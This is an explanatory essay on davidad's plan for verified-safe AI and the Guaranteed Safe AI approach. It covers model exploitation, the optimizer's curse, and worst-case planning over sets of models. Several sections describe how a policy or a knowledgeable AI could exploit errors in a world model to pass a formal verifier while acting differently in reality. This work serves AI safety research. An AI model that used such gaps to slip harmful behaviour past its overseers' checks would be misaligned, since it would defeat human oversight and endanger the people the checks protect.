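# When an optimizer exploits errors in a formal world model: the objection to davidad's plan for safe AI

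## What a proof about a world model does and does not establish

In 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* a way to get useful work out of a very powerful AI without trusting it. People would write a mathematical description of the world, accurate enough to predict the results of the AI's actions. The AI could then take only actions that a computer had proved safe within that description. Critics answer that this is a proof about the description rather than the world the AI acts in, and that a powerful search for good plans tends to find plans that look good only because the description is wrong somewhere.

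### The plan and its successors

davidad meant the plan as a stopgap. The AI would help to end what he calls the acute risk period, roughly the years in which some other, badly controlled AI could do irreversible damage. Building an AI to which humanity could defer for good is a harder problem, and he leaves it for later.

The work starts with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the world's state changes in response to the AI's actions. AI systems that davidad calls modellers would draft it from data and existing science, and human experts would review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explainer that davidad proofread, compares the result to a cross between Google Earth and a couple of video games. Other AI systems would help people write a *safety specification*, a formal statement in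 the model's language of which outcomes are acceptable. It would consist mostly of prohibitions.

A learning algorithm would then train inside the model until it produced a *policy*, a rule that fixes what the AI does in each situation it can observe. Finally, a program called the *verifier* checks a proof that the policy meets the specification inside the model. Untrusted AI can help look for the proof, because a bad hint can slow the verifier but cannot make it accept a false proof. If the human stakeholders approve, the policy runs for a limited period. The length of that period is unsettled; davidad first suggested that the top-level policy might run for some number of decades, whereas Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week, with a minute for the narrow policies under it.

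davidad has dropped Open Agency Architecture (OAA) as a proper name, but the design survives under others. At the Bletchley summit on AI safety in 2023 he, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark discovered how similar their ideas were, and a joint paper came of it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) to the family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The same year Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a research programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with the three components arranged as a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million behind it, and Nora Ammann, another author of the GSAI paper, now directs it.

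### The form of the guarantee

Write M for the world model, π for the policy and S for the specification. M takes a state of the world and an action and returns the probabilities of what happens next. π takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns its next action. Between them they fix the probability of every possible course of events, and the verifier bounds the total probability of the courses that break S:

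Pr( S is violated | π acts in M ) ≤ δ

Here δ is a small number that people choose in advance, perhaps one in a million. (In the fuller version M returns a set of probability distributions, to allow for uncertainty to which nobody can attach a number, and the bound has to hold for every member of the set.)

The bound establishes a lot about an AI because it covers every situation in the model, including those that no tester thought of. Safety researchers have several explanations of how a trained network could come to act badly in new circumstances, and davidad points out that a model checker would rule out the bad behaviour, relative to the specification, whichever explanation was true. People don't have to understand the network or the proof, only the program that checks the proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues think a few hundred lines of code are enough for that program.

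What everyone actually wants, though, is the same inequality with the real world, W, in place of M, and the proof alone doesn't supply it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the missing step in a footnote. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will then satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Where the proof leaves some probability δ of violation, the two sources of error add up:

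Pr( S is violated | π acts in W ) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the model holds for a hundred steps with a probability of about 90%, and for a thousand steps with a probability of about 37%. Over a hundred steps, the 10% chance that the model fails is so much larger than a δ of one in a million that a better proof, with a δ of one in a billion, would gain almost nothing. This is also why the plan limits how long a policy runs, since the model has fewer chances to be wrong over fewer steps.

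But ε is a judgement people make about the model, not something the verifier computes. That judgement has to hold in the situations this particular policy steers the world into, which may be quite unlike the ones where people checked the model.

### Three gaps

A policy can pass the verifier and still do harm. The proof rules out one possible cause, that the policy behaves differently inside the model from what people expected, as long as the policy that runs is the one the verifier examined. Meeting that condition takes some care. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds warns that a verification tool will reach irrelevant conclusions about a neural network if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers.

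There is also a gap between the specification and what people want. davidad responds with a hypothesis he calls Deontic Sufficiency, which is that people can find a modest list of conditions that make humanity's survival highly probable, without formalising everything they value. Kolly and Segerie report his example that you can protect someone's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

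The *model–reality gap* is any difference between what can happen in the model and what can happen in fact. It is a different problem from a specification that is too narrow. Suppose a verifier has approved the controller of a concert hall's loudspeakers because of a valid proof that the sound never reaches 80 decibels in the model. If the audience goes home with headaches from the flashing lights, the proof is still valid, but the specification was too narrow. If the sound reaches 95 decibels at the back because of an echo that the modellers missed, the proof is still valid and the specification was fine, but the model was wrong.

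### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

davidad put the model–reality gap at the head of his list of things that have to go right. His Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive model that "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period", and that a group of humans can fully understand this model in the way that people understand existing science. So the model has to be accurate enough for a particular job, and it has to be readable.

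In Kolly and Segerie's version of the hypothesis, people can build a simulation precise enough that checking an AI's behaviour inside it ensures proper behaviour outside it. They add that the simulation must use little enough compute that people can train a policy in it. Since the plan uses a set of models, they also require the set to be large enough that reality is not too far from it. davidad asks for enough accuracy to finish a task. Kolly and Segerie's claim is more demanding, or at least more explicit, because it requires the guarantee to carry over to the world, which is what critics doubt.

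Under this hypothesis they go through a series of difficulties, beginning with the amount of human knowledge that the model might have to contain. They answer in part that the model can leave out some of it, such as advanced physics. They argue that an AI that passes the check will be cautious: the model checker would stop it if it might interfere with the experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues have a tidier form of the same idea, in which the specification forbids the AI to take the system outside the domain where the theories are known to be accurate. This works for limits that the modellers know about, but it can't work for an error in a region that everyone assumed was safe, because nobody would have thought to exclude it.

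Kolly and Segerie return to the matter under the heading "Why Infra-Bayesianism", the name of the mathematics davidad would use for uncertainty without probabilities. They say outright that it does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns, the facts that nobody has thought to consider. Their list of "High level criticism" omits this problem, which may be the most serious one in the document. The list covers the plan's cost, how close to human-level AI the world would have to be before anyone could carry it out, its many moving parts, the political bargaining and the limits of reinforcement learning.

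Davidad claims that if any of the plan's hypotheses is false, people will be able to detect that before deployment, so the attempt will end in "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the hypothesis about verification, because a system without a proof would not be deployed. It is also convincing if the modellers fail to produce a model that they can understand. It is less convincing if they produce a model that they understand and believe, but that is wrong in a place where nobody looked. The verifier would issue the same certificate as for a correct model, so any warning before deployment would have to come from people auditing the model or from experiments. If neither revealed the error, the first warning would come after deployment, when observations stopped matching the predictions.

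### The map and the territory

davidad used to make this objection himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had for years advocated "provably beneficial" AI, and davidad, in a set of questions and answers that he wrote himself and posted under the plan, took up whether the OAA was basically the same thing. There was a lot of similarity, he answered. People, "including myself in the past", had criticised Russell on the ground that no formal model can prove anything about effects in the real world, because the map is not the territory. He now agreed with Russell that good enough maps were plausible. He attached a condition, however. Such maps were quite likely possible only with mathematics that makes explicit allowance for uncertainty to which no single probability applies, and he did not find that in Russell's published proposals. So the change of mind rests on a tool for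 making maps deliberately vague in places. In 2022 it was an expectation about that tool, and davidad had no worked example to show.

After critics raised the objection against GSAI, Ammann replied at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann considers Hatfield-Dodds's talk and a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson's best-known example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool called PropCheck on the lander's software, which guaranteed that the onboard programs would run as designed and would not fail because of bugs in the code. The guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even failures of the same programs caused by a short circuit or a defective transistor. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that one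 analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software, so perfect code would still have left roughly four fifths of the risk.

The sum averages over the history of Mars missions, so it is a poor guide to this lander. The example also differs somewhat from davidad's proposal, because PropCheck's users never tried to model Mars. If they had written equations for the wind, the parachute and the heat shield, a verifier could have bounded the probability of a crash. The engineers would then have had a proof about the landing, but they would still have had to ask how well they knew the Martian wind.

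Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in general terms. Hatfield-Dodds is friendly to the field, maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, and attended the workshop where the GSAI paper took shape. In a talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you've just moved it around a bit", since someone now has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the effort go directly into asking what could go wrong and why.

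Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but gives two answers. The first is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly place a temperature below 50 without giving a specific value. The second is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and under GSAI those beliefs are at least written down where other people can inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues had already made this second argument in 2024, using road testing as their example of a rival method. If a self-driving car drives a million miles without incident, a low estimated failure rate is probably justified, but only if driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, the estimate no longer holds, and the assumption behind it was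 never written down.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that testing escapes the problem, but it is weaker as a defence of the guarantee. A road test takes place in the real world, so its results reflect how tyres and rain actually behave, even where the engineers have misunderstood them. A proof applies only to the model, and if the model is wrong about rain, the policy may fail on the first wet day. Writing an assumption down makes it possible to check, but it is unclear whether anyone can check a model of the size that davidad has in mind. His successor, Ammann, acknowledges the burden in the 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, writing that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people have to audit these carefully. Hatfield-Dodds could agree with that. The disagreement is over whether moving the problem into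 the specs and assumptions makes it easier.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the GSAI paper, defends it differently in the discussion under Ammann's reply. He argues that the critics have the implication backwards. A complex system without a proof is very likely unsafe, because a sufficiently powerful AI will find and exploit any remaining weakness, though having a proof doesn't make safety easy. If he is right, proof is necessary, which is compatible with everything Dickson says about Mars. But his argument also counts against the plan, because a hole in the world model is a weakness that such an AI would exploit.

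Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the gap can be made small enough. The AI systems that people fear most are supposed to carry out complicated plans very reliably, which requires predicting the world well. If such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models are possible too. But this shows only that a model could be good enough for the AI to use. davidad's hypothesis requires one that humans can also read, and they doubt in the GSAI paper that anyone can model human behaviour in a way that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model allow for a range of things people might do, instead of trying to predict them closely.

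## Why searching for the best policy makes model errors worse

Engineers usually get safe results from slightly wrong models, but davidad's plan raises a further worry because of how it picks a policy. The world model will have errors, and some of them will give a policy a higher score than it deserves. Because the training algorithm keeps whatever scores well in the model, the policy it selects is more likely to depend on an error than a policy picked at random. This is *model exploitation*, a policy scoring well in a model because of the model's errors, and it can happen without anyone intending it. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models, calls it the "central vulnerability" of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) inside a learned model.

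The verifier doesn't undo this selection, because it uses the same model. If the model leaves out an echo, a policy that benefits from the omission scores higher in training and is then easier to verify. The size of this effect is less obvious, and so is whether more searching always increases it.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the simplest version of this problem the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

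Suppose all the candidate policies are equally good, and the model's score for each has a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A policy picked at random has an expected error of zero. The policy with the highest score ranks first only because of its error, and the model overestimates it on average by about 1.5 if there are 10 candidates, 3.2 if there are 1,000 and 4.9 if there are a million.

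The assumption that the policies are equally good matters a lot. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper's figures confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If the true quality of the policies varies as much as the errors do, the best of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of about 4.6, half of it error and half real quality. The score is still too high, but the policy is much better than average. If model errors always behaved like this, people could discount the winner's score and keep searching.

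Errors in a simulator can be concentrated in far fewer candidates, and a wider search of the same simulator is more likely to select one of them. Suppose one of the million equally good candidates from before triggers a glitch worth 10 points. Someone who tries 1,000 candidates at random will miss it 999 times out of 1,000. Someone who scores all million will pick it almost every time, because the highest score among the others is only about 5.

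*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) largely answers whether a model must contain errors that mislead a search. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. The paper proves that, if policies can vary smoothly, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality, or all policies have the same value in the model or in reality. At any policy, some small changes raise the value in the model and some raise it in reality. Unless these are always the same changes, some change raises the value in one and lowers it in the other. The result still holds among policies that are close to optimal, so it doesn't depend on bad policies that no training algorithm would produce.

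But the theorem covers reversals of any size, including ones too small to matter, and it doesn't show that a search will end up at one. Showing that requires examining how searches behave.

### Cheating at Doom

The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the network's version of the game and tested it in the real one.

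In early experiments the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some rounds. If a fireball started to form, the controller could put it out by moving. This worked only in the network's version of the game.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model more random by raising a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and compared its average scores (the figure after ± is the spread):

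| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The top row is striking but slightly misleading. At a temperature of 0.10 the monsters in the model don't shoot whatever the controller does, so it had no need to find a trick and no chance to learn to dodge. That model had simply lost the danger. The rows further down are more informative about search, because the added randomness makes tricks harder to find. At 1.15 the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in reality than in training. (Planning against the worst case, which davidad proposes, is a more principled way to make a model harder than the world.)

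The controller could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the game engine's memory. Davidad's policy wouldn't have that access, and the same trick would be harder to find from observations alone.

### When a longer search gives a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, directly measured the effect of continued search by running a planner on world models that other researchers had released. In the task with the clearest result, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, draws 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan in the simulator that stands in for the real world.

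Over 148 problems, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after the planner had run for 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plan would get closer and closer to the goal. By round 30, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point.

In round 10, on average 85% of the difference the model predicted between two candidate plans carried over to their results in the simulator. By round 20, only 44% did. The planner had already found most of the real improvements, so the predicted differences it was now choosing between were mostly model errors.

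Tian and colleagues traced these failures to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved one. The model learned both. It passed the usual validation test but underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent. The planner's bad plans used actions that were too large. After further training on corrected positions, the model's plans succeeded 82% of the time, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. This is unusually good evidence because the exploitation nearly disappeared when they removed one error.

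The model's scores separated failed plans from successful ones about as well as a coin toss, but two other checks helped without anyone correcting the data. Penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed raised the success rate from 39% to 61%, and testing whether the planned actions matched the movement that the model predicted raised it to 76%. davidad would also point out that this model is a neural network that people can't read. A physicist reviewing a written equation might well notice a missing factor of two.

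The effect also does not appear in every case. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved, but in the other six it lost at most 8%, including two with no loss. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports a large gain from searching more widely. On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into place, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of trials with a small search and 67.4% with a larger one. This is consistent with the results of Tian and colleagues, who also found little or no loss on Push-T. A small search may miss good plans. Searching more does harm only when the real improvements have run out and the model has an error that the planner can exploit.

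*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation on a task in which a jointed arm has to swing itself upright. The model's predicted returns were close to the real ones over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which lets it keep correcting for what actually happens. This is encouraging for a safety plan with short deployments, provided the system can recover from its first mistake.

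### How the error grows with time

The previous section used a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues in which the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A precise version of that condition would prevent the optimizer's curse.

The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the chances they give to the same event. If the model gives an echo a 2% chance and the true chance is 5%, the distance is at least 0.03. Suppose the model's predictions are within ε of the truth by this measure for every action in every state.

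We can also derive the earlier bound by imagining the policy running in the model and in the world side by side, from the same starting state. If two distributions are within ε of each other, we can sample from them jointly so that the results match with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the two runs have matched so far, the policy has received the same observations in both and takes the same action, so the next step also matches with probability at least 1 − ε. The runs therefore match for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. If the policy violates the specification in the world, then either it also does so in the model, which has probability at most δ, or the runs differ at some step, which has probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. Adding these gives the bound δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

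If ε is 0.0001, the model's errors add about 0.01 to the bound over 100 steps and about 0.63 over 10,000. If each step is one second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. Kolly and Segerie give the example of running a policy for a week. Keeping the added risk to 1% over that time would require an ε of about one in 60 million. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every mismatch as a disaster, and most would be harmless, but a proof can't assume that.

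*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a related result about how models rank policies. If a policy earns between 0 and 1 point per step, and the effective horizon (roughly, how many future steps count toward the score) is 10 steps, the wrong policy can score higher in the model by a margin of up to about 100 times the model's error. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 10,000 times the error.

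The bound for H steps holds for every policy, however hard anyone searched for it, because the model is assumed to be wrong by no more than ε anywhere. If people could establish that assumption for a small enough ε, most of the worry about optimization would go away.

Low average error on past data doesn't guarantee low error in the situations a policy will reach. A model could be exact in 9,999 out of 10,000 situations in the historical record and completely wrong in the remaining one, giving an average error of 0.0001. A policy that meets situations at about the same rates as the record has roughly a 1% chance of reaching the bad one within 100 steps. But if the model predicts a large reward there, training will favour a policy that goes straight to it. For that policy the relevant ε is 1, so the bound is useless.

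Past data also contains little about situations that nobody has brought about. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planners choose actions whether or not they resemble the training examples, which leads to states that are rare or absent in the training data, where the model's errors are large and compound. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, similarly distinguishes prediction from intervention. A model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety case requires knowing what happens when something changes the visibility.

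Even within the range of the data, a model that predicts better can produce worse plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a task with two rooms. Their errors in predicting one step ahead were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, where 1 is no better than assuming that nothing moves. With the longer of two time limits, plans made with them succeeded 80%, 14% and 26% of the time, so the least accurate version did best. Three versions on one task can't show that this is common, but they show that accurate one-step prediction doesn't guarantee successful plans.

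The usual fix is to try the planner's own actions, record what happens, and train the model on the results. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* proposes roughly this. It works in a simulator, where a failed plan does no harm, but nobody can collect such data for the disasters that davidad's specification is supposed to rule out. People would need some other reason to trust his model. Its advantage over a network trained on recordings is that it would rest partly on scientific laws, which people have good reason to believe hold in untested situations.

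### An AI that knows more than the model

In all these experiments, the search scored plans using only the model, which gave it no way to separate errors from facts. It therefore found only the errors that raised the score. Their effect in the real world played no part in the search, and usually the plan simply failed there.

An AI that knows facts about the world that the model omits or gets wrong could deliberately look for a policy that satisfies the specification in the model but does something else in reality. It could then use even errors that don't affect the score. Suppose the controller of the concert hall's loudspeakers can also unlock the fire doors by sending an odd signal that the modellers didn't know about. Sending the signal doesn't improve a policy's score in the model, so a search inside the model would find a policy that sends it only by chance. An AI that knew about the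 doors and wanted them open could add the signal to an otherwise fine policy, and it would still be possible to prove that the policy satisfies the specification in the model.

A commenter on davidad's 2022 post tried to restate the plan and listed some obvious difficulties. One was that whatever can find the policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". The commenter still thought that a theorem of this form would be worth having, perhaps even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligent adversary.

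davidad's design has an answer, which is to keep the policy ignorant. In a reply collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he says that the AI systems that help to build the world model would be thrown away. People would then construct a completely new policy that knows the world only through the model that humans have understood, with simulations to learn from and no direct access to data. Such a policy can't know about the fire doors if the model doesn't include them.

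This is a good answer to deliberate exploitation, if people can keep to it. That looks harder in Kolly and Segerie's account of the plan, where pretrained language models supply the first ideas for the policy search, and these ideas go into the network's starting state. Language models are trained on a great deal of information about the world that isn't in the formal model. The systems that draft the formal model also have information that isn't in it, and they could leave a flaw in it that the plan relies on human reviewers to find. Keeping information about the real world out of the policy search also doesn't prevent accidental exploitation, since the Doom controller learned its exploit without any exposure to the real game.

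A clever enough policy might still work out facts about the real world from flaws in the model. davidad considers whether an AI could deduce from the best available theory that the real dynamics must be different. He would patch such holes while building the model, but he suspects there aren't many. He thinks known data mostly fails to settle the open questions of physics, even for an AI with enormous computing power. He may well be right about physics, but the error Tian and colleagues found was a mislabelled position. In the discussion under Kolly and Segerie's explainer, one reader asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in the AI's computers. Another replied that training could penalise any action for which the model doesn't exclude such an exploit, but the model would then have to represent the limits of its own knowledge.

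davidad also says that people would accept only one sort of argument from a superintelligence, namely a demonstration that its proposed policy meets the formal specification in the model. This stops it from talking people into a bad plan. A policy that uses a hole in the model comes with exactly that sort of demonstration, though, so the rule gives no protection here.

Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests limiting the AI's choice of solution. If the verifier also requires a proof that the solution is the only one, the AI can either give that solution or decline to answer, so it has at most one bit of influence. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, people could cap the number of acceptable solutions. Ten bits of choice would leave the AI about 1,000 policies to pick from, and twenty bits about a million. This would make it much harder for the AI to deliberately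 slip something into a valid solution. Limiting choice doesn't help if the only valid solution in the model depends on an error in the model.

Ammann also limits GSAI to systems powerful enough to add significantly to the harm that rogue actors can do, but "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico", that is, by computation alone. An AI beyond that limit could know physics that the model lacks and that no human reviewer would notice was missing. But Ammann still includes systems that might manipulate people, copy themselves out of their developers' control or do research on their own. Such a system wouldn't need new physics to get past the verifier, because knowing about something as ordinary as the fire doors would be enough.

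## Planning against the worst case in a set of models

davidad's main answer to model errors is to stop relying on one model. The modellers would describe a whole set of models, wide enough that they are confident reality is somewhere in it, and the verifier would have to prove the safety bound for every member. A policy that looks safe only because of an error in one model should then fail the check in another.

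### Uncertainty without probabilities

If a ball is drawn at random from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls, its colour is uncertain, but the chance of red is known to be 50%. If the urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, the chance of red is unknown too. Uncertainty to which nobody can give a single probability is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight.

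*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the mathematics with these two urns. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on red from the second urn than from the first, and they pay an equally low price for a bet on black from the second urn. A range of probabilities explains this. If someone thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet by its worst case, each bet on the second urn is worth $40. No single probability explains these prices, because the chances of red and black add up to 100%, so the two bets on either urn should together be worth $100.

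The general form of such a range is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, and convex means that it includes every weighted average of its members. Neither condition affects any decision, because adding the boundary and the averages leaves the worst case where it was. For a credal set C, the worst-case expected value of a policy π is

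V(π, C) = min over μ in C of V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the expected value of π if μ is the true model. A worst-case planner picks the policy with the highest V(π, C). If a policy scores 1 for meeting the safety specification and 0 for violating it, this is the policy whose highest failure probability anywhere in the set is lowest.

Averaging over the set would be simpler, but the average is again a single distribution, with definite predictions about things that nobody knows. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a powerful predictor chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, who thinks each answer equally likely. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he bets. But he has only a one in four chance of being right about both questions, and the rest of the time the predictor can ask one he gets wrong, so he loses about 48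 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, who uses a credal set that allows for the choice of question to depend on the answers, declines to bet. A planner with one model has a problem similar to Bob's, because its search picks out the cases in which the model is wrong.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism* applies credal sets to learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a list of credal sets, each of which may describe only part of what happens. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a world that is an endless string of bits, and the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero. The credal set for this hypothesis contains every distribution in which the even bits are zero, whatever the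 odd bits are. If the world is inside one of the sets, the learner can discover this and use it.

Kosoy says in the interview that sets of probabilities were an old idea. Infra-Bayesianism added a link to reinforcement learning and some more general objects, which let a learner update its beliefs without contradicting its earlier plans. davidad mostly needs the sets of probabilities. He would leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension that treats the agent as part of the physical world, because he expects policies based on it to fail conservative safety tests.

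### Accurate without being exact

Ammann's point that a model can be accurate without being exact comes from formal methods, where a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that safety depends mainly on soundness.

The modellers should aim for a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If no behaviour the model allows violates the specification, no behaviour of the real system does either. A safe system can still fail this check, because the model may allow violations that the real system cannot produce.

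Ammann's example is a guarantee that a particular virus will not infect people. Andrew Dickson had argued that predicting virulence would require simulating the whole body, molecule by molecule. Ammann answers that it is enough to model whether any pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This would require modelling only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. Because the test overapproximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

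This greatly reduces the modeling work, and it shows how a model can ignore most of biology and still support a guarantee. But the guarantee now depends on two exact claims that people have to get right: that the list of surface proteins is complete, and that the virus has no other way to do harm.

### Selection can't beat a correct set

Suppose the real world, W, is a member of C. Then for every policy π,

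V(π, W) ≥ V(π, C)

because the minimum of a collection of numbers can't be higher than any number in it. That is the whole proof. It holds for every policy at once, so it holds for the one that the search picks, however many candidates the search went through. The optimizer's curse needs some scores that are too high, and here there are none. An AI that knows more than the modellers can't get round the bound either. It may prefer a policy that does badly in the real world, but no policy can do worse there than its certificate allows.

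The condition that W is in C is weaker than it may sound. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) requires only that at each step the true probabilities lie within the set that the model allows for the chosen action. They can change from one step to the next, and even depend on what the AI did earlier, as long as they stay within that set. But if they fall outside it, and the closest member of the set is wrong by up to ε at each step, the error term from the previous section, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ over H steps, applies again.

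A small example shows what the set protects against. A planner has to choose between two actions:

| Action | Best guess of failure probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.02 |
| B | 0.002 | 0 to 0.10 |

A planner that uses best guesses picks B, which looks five times safer. A worst-case planner picks A, because A fails at most 2% of the time and B might fail 10% of the time. If B's true failure probability is 8%, B fails 40 times as often as the first planner expected, while the second planner's certificate for A is true.

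Now suppose the modeller was overconfident and gave B a range of 0 to 0.01, though the true probability of failure is still 0.08. The worst-case planner compares 0.01 with 0.02 and picks B. It certifies that B fails at most 1% of the time, but the true rate is eight times that. The planner calculated correctly and was as cautious as before, but the error is now in the boundary of the set instead of in the probabilities.

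Searching makes this kind of error matter more, just as it does with best guesses. If there are 1,000 actions, all with correct upper limits of at least 0.02 except for one that a modeller mistakenly put at 0.01, a worst-case planner will choose that one every time. So model exploitation is still possible, but it now requires a range that is too narrow on the dangerous side. This is a real improvement, because a modeller who is unsure about a limit can raise it, and raising it can't make a certificate false. (Raising too many limits leaves the AI with nothing it is allowed to do, which is the subject of the next section.)

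### Computing the bound

In the Open Agency Architecture, a verified simulator would give the learning algorithm what davidad calls pessimized rollouts. A rollout is a simulated run of the policy, and in a pessimized one the simulator produces the worst case for that policy that the set of models allows. davidad compares this to adversarial training, in which a developer looks for inputs that make a system fail, except that the simulator's results would come with formal guarantees.

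An interval Markov decision process is one of the simplest models in which a program can do such a calculation. It has states, actions and, for each action in each state, a range for the probability of every possible next state. Suppose the controller of the concert hall's loudspeakers chooses a setting. In the model, the probability that the sound is normal a second later is 90–98%, that feedback is building up 1–8%, and that the sound is over the limit of 80 decibels 0.1–1%. Feedback leads to a violation at most 20% of the time, and normal sound never does. To find the worst case, the program gives sound over the limit the highest probability in its range, 1%, then does the same for feedback, 8%, and leaves 91% for normal sound. The worst-case probability of a violation is therefore 1% + 8% × 20%, or 2.6%. The program repeats this for every state, working backwards from the last step.

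Each of these sums takes little computation, but the number of states multiplies with everything the model describes, and a model of physical systems can have infinitely many. *Branch-and-bound* avoids checking every state separately by calculating limits for whole groups of possibilities. Say people want a proof that a policy fails less than 1% of the time. The program quickly calculates an upper limit on the failure rate for all the possibilities together and gets 5%, which is too loose to prove the claim. It then splits the possibilities into two groups, perhaps a full hall and a half-empty one, and calculates a limit for each. If the limit for the half-empty hall is 0.6%, that group is finished, and the program keeps splitting the other. The proof is complete when every group's limit is below 1%.

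AI can help by suggesting where to split. As with hints to the verifier, a bad suggestion only wastes time, because the program calculates every bound by rules that people have already proved correct. davidad relies on such methods partly because he thinks speeding up a calculation would give the AI systems involved little opportunity to collude or seek power. He also claims that a program can find a sound bound in finite time even for a model with infinitely many states, though the bound may not be tight enough to be useful.

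According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, thanks to branch-and-bound. But verifying a network by itself, for instance proving that small changes to an image don't change its label, is much easier than verifying what a policy will do to the world over thousands of steps. davidad doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He thinks the hard part is creating a framework for building large models out of smaller ones, and that AI would then have to help find the proofs.

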